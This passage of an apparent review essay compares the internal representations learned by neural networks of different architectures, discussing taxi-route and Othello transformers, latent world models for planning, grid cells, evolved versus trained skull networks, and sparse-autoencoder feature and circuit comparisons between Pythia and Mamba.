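However, the shortest-path network contains more information about position than the figure of 12.7% suggests. In a separate experiment on that network, a trained linear probe identified the current intersection 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the method based on averages. But interventions along the probe's directions succeeded less often than those based on averages, in 20.5% of cases against 35.5%. The training data may therefore have changed how the network encodes and uses position at least as much as it changed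 the information encoded.

The narrower networks encode position at much later layers than the wider network. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that a narrow residual stream forces a network to spread the computation over more layers. But the narrow networks were also trained with a different batch size and for six passes through the data instead of one. The longer training could also explain why they made fewer illegal moves than the wider network, even though the maps in both were about equally good. So these results don't show whether larger networks learn more similar world models, as the convergence hypothesis predicts.

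The last two networks are the easiest to compare because they differ only in their objective. Both predict the next token, but one also predicts its own next internal state. The extra objective raised the street probe's accuracy from 81.9% to 94.8%. This makes sense, since the streets determine which intersection follows a move.

A second test of the streets gave the opposite result. Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's direction, followed it with a move, and checked whether the correct next intersection was among the five whose directions grew most. It was among them in 39.7% of cases without the extra objective and 17.5% with it. They trust the probe more because the second test uses artificial, averaged activations and provides only one earlier position. Their preference is reasonable, but the evidence for better street encoding then depends on one kind of measurement and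 one network per objective.

The comparison gives strong evidence that training data can matter more than width, but it cannot show what a recurrent network would learn from the same routes, because all five networks are transformers.

### Several rule sets in one network

Othello allows a more precise test of the data's influence, because an experimenter can change the rules. In *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), each transformer had the same architecture as the original Othello network. Some learned one game and others learned two, with 20 million move sequences from each. The variants were:

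- NoMidFlip, in which a move flips only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line.
- DelFlank, in which enclosed discs disappear, players may move next to any of their own discs, and the starting position is different.
- Iago, which has the rules of ordinary Othello but a scrambled assignment of tokens to squares.

To compare performance across games with different numbers of legal moves, Chawla and colleagues used the score

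α = 1 − KL(P ‖ Q) / KL(P ‖ U).

P is the correct distribution over next moves, Q is the network's prediction, and U gives all moves equal probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a prediction is from the correct distribution. A perfect predictor scores 1 and uniform guessing scores 0. Every network scored above 0.98 on the games it had learned.

Networks that had learned both ordinary Othello and a variant used a shared representation of the board for the two games. A probe trained on one game could change discs in the network's representation of the other almost as effectively as a probe trained on that other game. This held even for DelFlank, the variant whose rules differ most from Othello's.

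The network's representations of Othello and Iago differed almost entirely by a rotation. The probes' directions for the two games had a cosine similarity of about 0.03, which rose to 0.98 after the best rotation. A rotation in 512 dimensions can bring even random probes to 0.68, so the increase overstates how well the representations agree, but a second test also supports the agreement. When Chawla and colleagues gave the network Othello moves and applied a single fixed rotation to its activations at any one of the first seven layers, it predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. Without the rotation, α was −2.9.

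NoMidFlip conflicts with ordinary Othello because the same moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards. In the mixed network, the two games' codes for a square differed most where the boards were most likely to disagree. At the last layer, the probability of disagreement explained 95% of the variation in how much the codes differed. A small group of components in the fourth and fifth layers determined which rules the network applied. On ambiguous sequences, moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 0.48 of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in just one game. When Chawla and colleagues steered the components in that group, this share rose to 0.68 in one direction and fell to 0.01 in the other.

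The mixed network for Othello and DelFlank treated ambiguous sequences differently. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in Othello after ten moves. A longer sequence that is legal in both games therefore almost certainly comes from Othello, and also representing the DelFlank board would barely improve a good predictor's accuracy. On such sequences, probes at the fifth layer read the Othello board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%.

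The frequency of ambiguous games in the data affected whether a network tracked one board or two, even when the architecture stayed the same. Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once and always mixed the games in equal parts, so it is unclear how much the results would vary with other seeds or proportions.

### Equal probe scores, unequal plans

Changing the objective can alter what a world model is good for without noticeably changing what a probe can read from it. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, trained versions of LeWM with the same encoder and predictor but different additional objectives. A planner then used each model to choose actions. It tried out many action sequences inside the model and preferred those with the lowest cost

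‖ẑ − z_goal‖²,

where ẑ is the predicted final representation and z_goal is the representation of an image of the goal.

This planner compares plans by how far each would end from the goal in the model's representation, so stretching the representation can change its choice. Suppose plan A would miss the goal by two units horizontally and plan B by three units vertically, which makes A better. If the representation doubles all horizontal distances, A appears to miss by four units and B by three, so the planner chooses B. A linear probe can still recover both positions perfectly because it can rescale the horizontal axis. A network could also correct the stretch easily if its next layer can learn to undo it, but a planner with a fixed distance measure can't.

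The table shows results after one pass through the training data for PushT, the task of pushing a T-shaped block. The rank correlation measures how well the planner's cost orders random plans by their real outcomes.

| Objective | State probe, R² | Action probe, R² | Goal-action probe, R² | Rank correlation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next representation (LeWM) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 49.3% |
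| Also infer the action between two successive states | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 64.0% |
| Also infer the demonstrated action from the current state and the goal | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 92.7% |

The probe scores differ by at most about 0.03, while success ranges from 49% to 93%. The probe scores did reflect a complete failure. Without the regulariser that keeps representations from collapsing, R² for the state was −6.14 and success fell to 2%.

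Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to a better geometry for planning. That explanation fits the first improvement, which came with a higher rank correlation. It does not explain the second, when success rose by nearly 29 points but the correlation stayed about the same. Among the best plans the planner found, the correlation was close to zero for every version. Some other property of the representation or its predictions must also have mattered.

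Most of the advantage on PushT was also temporary. After ten passes through the data, the version with both extra objectives succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with a published result of 96% for LeWM. The differences were larger on two of the other three tasks, up to nine points. Wang and colleagues trained only one network per configuration, so the effect of the random seed on success is unknown. The PushT result suggests that when architectures are compared after a fixed amount of training, a difference in learning speed can look like a difference in what the networks eventually learn.

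### Grid cells and the choice of target

Neuroscientists had an earlier dispute about what a network's task can explain. Grid cells are neurons in rats and other mammals that fire whenever the animal is at one of many places arranged in a triangular lattice. In 2018, two groups reported that recurrent networks developed similar units when they learned to estimate position from movement, a task called path integration. This suggested that the task itself might explain grid cells.

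In 2022, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged the idea that networks develop grid cells simply by learning path integration. They trained thousands of networks with different architectures and settings, and most learned path integration without developing grid cells. Grid cells appeared mainly when the experimenter trained the network to output the activity of simulated place cells, each of which responds to one location, instead of two coordinates. Even then, the result depended on the shape of the place cells' response.

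Sorscher and colleagues replied that a theory they had published in 2019 already predicted when grid cells should appear. According to the theory, a network learns the spatial waves that best reproduce its target. Suppose each place cell has an excited centre of width σ and an equally strong inhibited surround twice as wide. The strength of waves with frequency k in this target is

F(k) = exp(−σ²k²/2) − exp(−2σ²k²).

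This is zero at k = 0 and greatest at about k = 0.96/σ, which corresponds to a wavelength of 6.5σ. Without the surround, only the first term remains, and it is greatest at k = 0, so no particular spacing stands out. With the surround, if the network's activity cannot be negative, the theory favours combinations of three waves at angles of 60 degrees, which form a triangular lattice.

On this account, the targets that Schaeffer and colleagues used often did not meet the theory's conditions, so the failures they reported are not a sign of fragility. But the theory also confirms that path integration alone does not determine the representation, since the experimenter sets the spacing of the lattice by choosing σ. Whether this undermines grid-cell models depends on how realistically the targets describe the brain.

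Networks that solve the same task can represent position differently because their outputs have different formats. If an experimenter trained a transformer to output coordinates and an LSTM to output place-cell activity, finding a lattice only in the LSTM would be weak evidence about the effect of recurrence.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Two networks can give the same output on every possible input and still differ in internal structure. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that each draw the same image of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour values. Because the image covers all inputs, it shows everything the network does. An experimenter can also display each neuron's activation as an image.

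The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people chose images they liked and an evolutionary algorithm produced variations of them. The users had no set target. Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered network that computes the same function. They then gave a copy of this architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

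The evolved and trained networks produce effectively identical images, but their neurons differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers, and some neurons correspond to features such as the eyes or mouth. Changing a single weight can make the skull open its mouth or wink. In the trained network, most neurons show irregular patches, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the image.

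Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network produce things that one shared part could produce, such as the two halves of a symmetrical face. It is entangled because features that should vary independently affect each other. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models trained by gradient descent may have the same problem, which could make it harder for them to generalise and learn.

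The two networks share an architecture, so the contrast comes from how their weights were found. In the evolved network's history, symmetry appeared long before the skull, and later networks inherited it. But evolution also shaped the architecture by adding connections and selecting the neurons' activation functions. Gradient descent started from the finished architecture.

There are several reasons not to generalise from the skull to large models:

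- The networks learned one image each. A network that had to draw many skulls might benefit much more from a shared representation of symmetry. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it.
- The neurons may be the wrong coordinates in which to look for order. Kumar and colleagues found the same disorder with principal components and with random changes to all the weights, which makes this objection less likely but does not rule out every other set of coordinates.
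- Gradient descent may not be the cause. In earlier work, the same evolutionary algorithm produced larger, more complicated networks when it had to reproduce a fixed image. Having a fixed target may matter more than the learning algorithm.
- Architecture may matter after all. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent does find compositional solutions to such tasks, within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns.

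*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replicated Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of human users. One resulting skull network was less fractured than the network trained by gradient descent, but its neurons did not represent features such as the eyes and mouth separately. Open-ended search without human preferences may therefore not be enough to produce that separation, although a single network is weak evidence.

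The evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but made a mistake with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has separate mechanisms for the same sum, but a single mechanism could also fail if one kind of input interferes with it more than another. Kumar and colleagues also cite the incoherent taxi routes as possible evidence of fractured knowledge, though Beckmann and colleagues later found an accurate map in the model that produced those routes.

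Still, the skull networks show that two networks with the same architecture can behave identically on every input but have different internal structures. The difference could matter if the networks are trained further. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses such pairs to argue that the more orderly networks are less likely to lose what they have learned when they are trained on something new.

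### An experiment that could separate the causes

To find out how much of a difference is due to architecture, experimenters would have to vary all these factors independently. The Manhattan map would suit this experiment, because its states are known and the effect of the data is already clear. The experiment could combine three architectures (transformer, LSTM and Mamba), two kinds of route (random walks and shortest paths), two objectives (with and without prediction of the next latent state) and two sizes. With five seeds for each of the 24 combinations, it would require 120 networks.

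Both kinds of route would need the same number of distinct tokens, and each network would make the same number of passes through them. One set of runs would have to match the two sizes by parameter count, and another would have to match them by width. Every network would also be tested on the same trips, including long ones.

The next move is easier to predict on a shortest path than on a random walk, so equal accuracy is not a fair standard for comparing the two kinds of route. The score α from MetaOthello would help, since it measures performance against the best possible prediction. Experimenters could compare the networks when they reach α = 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, and again after equal amounts of training. If an LSTM and a transformer differ after equal training but not at equal α, the only difference the test has detected between the architectures is how fast they learn.

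At each point, the experimenters would measure the position code with averages and linear probes, and compare it with the code in untrained networks. They would also copy position codes between rides to test whether the networks use them. They could test the explanation based on the order of learning by giving some networks the same rides in a different order, such as short trips before long ones.

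The effect of architecture might depend on the training data. Suppose that transformers and LSTMs both identify 99% of intersections after training on random walks, but that after training on shortest paths, transformers identify 15% and LSTMs 60%. The LSTM's average advantage of 22.5 points would be misleading, because architecture would have no effect with random walks, which require the exact position, and a large effect with shortest paths, which do not. An experiment that used only one kind of route would miss this difference.

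## Features and circuits in transformer and Mamba language models

The intersections of Manhattan give an experimenter a fixed list of states to probe for, but ordinary text has no such list. Sparse autoencoders let experimenters compare language models without one. They break each model's activations into features, such as one that is active on percentage signs, and the experimenter then checks which features the models share. Researchers have mostly compared Pythia with Mamba, because both families include small models that use the same tokeniser and were trained on the same text, the Pile.

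### Matching features by when they are active

A sparse autoencoder has a single hidden layer, usually much wider than the activation vector x that it receives. For each feature i it computes

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

and then reconstructs the activation as

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training brings x̂ close to x, while a penalty keeps most features at zero for any given token. The directions dᵢ form the dictionary. An experimenter can compare features from two language models by running both on the same text, rather than comparing the directions directly, because the models' activation spaces have unrelated coordinates. Two features match if they are active on the same tokens to a similar degree.

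Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used this method on Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features after every block and ran both models on a million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature, they recorded the highest correlation with any Mamba feature:

ρᵢ = maxⱼ corr(vᵢ, wⱼ),

where vᵢ and wⱼ list how active the two features are on every token. The average was 0.74, and more than 30% of Pythia's features had a partner with a correlation above 0.95. Individual neurons, by contrast, showed almost no similarity between the models.

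Two further comparisons without Mamba put the average into perspective.

| What differs from the first set of Pythia features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| The autoencoder's seed | 0.81 |
| The language model's seed, with new autoencoders | 0.76 |
| The architecture (Mamba), with new autoencoders | 0.74 |

Features from two sets of autoencoders trained on the same language model had an average match score of only 0.81. The average score between Pythia and Mamba was 0.02 lower than the average between two Pythia models. For more than 60% of the features, the match in Mamba was about as good as the match in the second Pythia, and for 90% the difference lay between −0.22 and 0.14. Repeating the comparison with RWKV gave similar, slightly lower scores.

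This is good evidence that the architecture has little effect on most features that autoencoders find. But an average could hide a minority of features that only one architecture has. The search also covered 24 dictionaries in Mamba and 12 in the second Pythia, so Mamba had more chances of a high score.

The best-matched features, with correlations close to 1, are typically very simple ones that respond to a single token, such as a digit or a punctuation mark. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the features for complexity, the more complex ones tended to match less well, both in Mamba and in the second Pythia. Features with correlations below about 0.2 mostly had no recognisable meaning. Both models receive the current token as input, so a shared feature for that token is weak evidence of what they have learned. None of the comparisons included an untrained baseline.

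### Features that depend on the autoencoder

If a Mamba feature has no partner in Pythia, the cause may be the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds. Because both dictionaries described the same activation space, they could compare the features' directions directly. They matched the features one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors eᵢ and once using the decoder vectors dᵢ. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

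Only 42% of the 32,768 features in a dictionary for one layer of Pythia-160M met this standard, and 30% of the 131,000 features in a dictionary for Llama 3 8B did. Across nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in one dictionary still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had a clear meaning, so they weren't just noise. A feature that seems unique to Mamba could therefore exist in Pythia too, and an autoencoder trained with a different seed might have found it.

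The autoencoder's settings also matter. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with longer training and less with larger dictionaries. Autoencoders with a sparsity penalty, the type that Wang and colleagues used, were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of features active. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million activations. For one type, 2% of features strictly matched the reference after training on 5 million activations and 29% after 50 million. Even the autoencoders trained on little data reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference. Two dictionaries with equal reconstruction quality may therefore not be equally suitable for a comparison.

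Some of this instability reflects only the choice of coordinates. If activations vary over a plane, one autoencoder might place its features along the horizontal and vertical axes and another along the diagonals. No individual feature would match, although both dictionaries cover the same plane. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that unstable features tend to lie in subspaces that recur from seed to seed, and that each unstable feature has little effect on reconstruction or prediction. The best candidates for a real difference between architectures would be features that recur across many Pythia models and autoencoders but never appear in Mamba.

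### Unequal dictionaries

A newer comparison reports almost total agreement, but its evidence is much weaker. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They recorded only whether each feature was active and scored pairs of features by

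J = (tokens on which both are active) / (tokens on which at least one is active).

Researchers comparing Mamba and Pythia conclude that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a Pythia feature. But the best matches all scored between 0.23 and 0.41, and the researchers chose their alignment threshold of 0.35 based on this range. Even in the best-matched pair, both features were active on fewer than half of the tokens where either was active.

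Two features can also reach a score of this size without sharing any meaning. If a Mamba feature is active on 38% of tokens, a Pythia feature that is always active will score 0.38 with it, whatever the two represent. Scores for random pairs of features would help rule this out, but Nagaraj and colleagues leave that test to future work.

They also acknowledge that their dictionaries differ in size, with 32,768 features for Pythia and 12,288 for Mamba. This affects their explanation of the few features that didn't align. One Mamba feature responded to slashes in web addresses, hyphens in school grades and capital letters in a Spanish word, whereas its closest Pythia feature responded only to line breaks after times in tables. They suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to combine unrelated cases. However, dictionary size could also explain the difference, because Pythia's dictionary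 has 2.7 times as many features and so has more room for specialised ones. One pair of features isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Correcting such a mismatch can make a relative difference larger. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) originally reported 283 features that responded selectively to market regimes in Mamba and 170 in a transformer. The revision withdraws these figures because the autoencoders had inputs of different dimensions. With equal inputs and dictionaries, the counts were 115 and 20. Both models classified the regime no better than chance on an independent label, so the additional features didn't give Mamba a better representation of the market.

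### An induction circuit in two architectures

Two models could have similar features but combine them differently, so Wang and colleagues also compared the models' induction circuits. A circuit is a set of connected components that together perform a task. An induction circuit predicts that whatever followed a token earlier in the text will follow it again. For example, after "Grace Hopper wrote … Grace", it predicts "Hopper".

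In a transformer, two attention heads together complete a name that appeared earlier in the text, such as "Grace Hopper". An early head adds information about "Grace" to the vector at "Hopper". When "Grace" occurs again, a later head attends to the position whose preceding token was "Grace" and copies the token there, "Hopper", to the output.

Mamba has no attention heads. Besides its recurrent state, each block has a short convolution, which mixes the vector at the current token with those at the three tokens before it. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit by path patching, a form of interchange intervention in which the change can reach the output only along chosen connections. They used random sequences in which the repeated tokens were between 8 and 128 positions apart:

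- Replacing the recurrent state at layer 17 lowered the correct token's score by 8 to 10 points. No other layer lowered it by much more than 2.
- Replacing the input to that state lowered the score by 9 to 17 points at the token after "Hopper", here "wrote". At "Grace" and "Hopper" themselves, it had almost no effect.
- Altering what the convolution received from either "Grace" or "Hopper" lowered the score by 8 to 15 points.

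Mamba therefore combines the two names in the convolution and writes the pair into its recurrent state one token late. Wang and colleagues call this pattern "off-by-one" and also found it in a task where the model has to name the recipient of a gift. The architecture doesn't require the delay, since the convolution can access both names at "Hopper". Wang and colleagues don't know why the delay occurs.

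The delay is a difference in where the models store the pair, and it is probably trivial for comparing world models. Both models associate "Hopper" with "Grace" and retrieve the association when "Grace" returns. Mamba loses nothing in the meantime, because its convolution still has access to the last few tokens. But an experimenter who looked for the pair in the recurrent state at "Hopper" could wrongly conclude that Mamba had failed to store it.

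The delay could matter if the first name were repeated immediately after the pair, as in "Grace Hopper Grace". Mamba would then have to store the pair and retrieve it at the same token. It might still succeed, because it updates its state before reading from it. The gaps between repetitions in the experiment were too long to test this.

Memory capacity is a more substantive difference, because Mamba has to fit all the pairs into a fixed-size state. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses simplified versions of both architectures. State-space models could maintain a belief optimally, but when they had to select the relevant part of the history, they needed exponentially greater width than attention to achieve the same rate of regret (the loss beyond that of the best possible predictor). The two induction circuits may therefore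 perform equally well with a few pairs but differ with thousands.

### Variance and knowledge

Transformers and Mamba models have similar features and circuits, but the variance in their activations is distributed quite differently. In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) compared the transformers Pythia and Falcon with the state-space models Mamba and FalconMamba, at about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. A single direction accounted for a disproportionate share of the variance in the transformers, while the variance in the state-space models was spread much more evenly over many directions.

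Attention seems to cause the difference. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also examined Jamba2, a hybrid with both attention and Mamba layers. The leading direction became more dominant after each attention layer and less dominant over the Mamba layers that followed. This is unusually good evidence that architecture has an effect, because both kinds of layer are in one network, trained on the same data with the same objective.

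Variance isn't the same as knowledge, however. To find out how many dimensions factual information occupies, they trained linear probes on sentences about relations such as a person's occupation or a country's capital. They wrote the probe's weight matrix as

W = AB,

where A reduces the activation to r numbers and B turns those numbers into scores for the possible answers. At the same r, probes were about equally accurate on both architectures. Removing the directions with the most variance also harmed the probes to a similar extent. The transformers' dominant direction is therefore not where they concentrate their factual knowledge.

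Compressing the activations had similar effects on both models' predictions too, except in Mamba's last layer, which was much more sensitive. Mostly the same tokens were neighbours in both models. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz equalised the variance in all directions and calculated CKA, the scores were low for general text but much higher for sentences about a single relation. On the ladder of equivalences, an uneven stretch can explain the difference in variance, but not the low CKA scores, because equalising the variance had already removed the stretch.

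*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Mamba stores knowledge in relatively few overlapping subspaces. The researchers disturbed the parts of Mamba-130M's activations that vary most with its state updates. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts, rose by between 46% and 475% for all nine factual relations tested. In GPT-2 Small, it fell for seven of the nine.

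That inference is doubtful. For a later experiment, Mohan and colleagues selected 668 of Mamba's 768 subspaces by similar criteria, which is most of them. Disturbing that much of a layer could harm predictions however the model stores its knowledge. GPT-2 also started with higher perplexity on every relation, so the two models weren't equally good at the task.

The choice of layer also affects the comparison. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) compares Mamba with four transformers by checking whether the same inputs are nearest neighbours in each model. At the final layer, the average match was 0.230 for pairs that included Mamba and 0.388 for pairs of transformers. Three quarters of the way through the networks, the gap was only 0.014. Three of the transformers reorganised their representations substantially at the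 last layer, and in similar ways, while Mamba changed much less. Comparing only the last layer would therefore have greatly overestimated the difference, though an experiment with one state-space model can't establish that all such models behave like this.

### Shared dictionaries and transplanted activations

Researchers can train one dictionary for several models instead of matching separate dictionaries afterwards. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) does this for four language models with about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 500, for example, is meant to represent the same thing in all four. Each model's features are trained to reconstruct the other models' activations as well as its own.

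The shared dictionary retained 96.6% of the variance that separate autoencoders explained. When each model selected its features alone, correlations between models were 1.8 times as high as for separate dictionaries matched afterwards. After Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary, new models could use it with only a new encoder and decoder.

A shared description is therefore possible, but this doesn't prove that the models independently arrived at the same features, because the training objective itself promotes agreement. The four original models are also all transformers. The variance lost is small but may be important. When Ognev and colleagues replaced activations with reconstructions, the shared dictionary distorted the models' predictions 20% more on average than separate dictionaries did, and 66% more for Qwen3. The lost features could include some that only one model has.

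A more demanding test is to move an activation from one model into another and see whether it has the expected effect. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* trained small networks to translate middle-layer activations between models. For three pairs of decoder-only transformers, the translated activation was closer to the correct question's activation than to those of the other 19 questions in 45% to 50% of cases. For FLAN-T5, whose encoder lets every token attend to later ones, the figure was 5%, the rate expected by chance.

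The study then inserted translated activations while the receiving model was generating text. Only one of the three decoder-only pairs, Qwen2 to Phi-3, showed an effect. The text was closest to the original question in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the inserted activation came from a different question. Even then, the text was usually only related to the original question. For example, a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle led to text about the number of legs on animals.

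This is weak evidence in either direction because there were few trials and the result was barely significant. The models also differed in size, training and numerical precision, so architecture may not have caused the failures. All of the models were transformers, and moving activations between a transformer and Mamba remains untested.

### Features of text and features of the world

Most of these experiments study how models process text. An induction circuit, for example, can work without representing what the text describes. Given "The lamp is on. Ben switches it off. The lamp is", copying the word that followed the earlier "is" produces "on", while a model that tracks the lamp's state should produce "off". Finding the same copying circuit in Pythia and Mamba therefore doesn't show that they share a world model or that either has one.

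The factual relations are more relevant to world models, since a country's capital is a fact about the world. But such facts stay fixed while the model reads, unlike the position of a taxi or the discs on an Othello board. Jiang's comparison of bracket depth in Pythia and Mamba comes closer to studying how a model tracks a changing state, although bracket depth is a property of the text, not the world.

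The main feature comparisons also used the residual stream and left out Mamba's recurrent state. Two models with nearly the same features at each token could still store different information about earlier events.

Othello would allow a direct test. An experimenter could train a transformer and a Mamba network on the same games, train several autoencoders on each network, and match the features by their activity. The experimenter could then check each matched feature against the true board to see whether it stands for an opponent's disc on a particular square or only for the last move. If a feature stood for a disc, and changing it in each network changed the predicted moves as the rules require, the two networks would share part of a world model.
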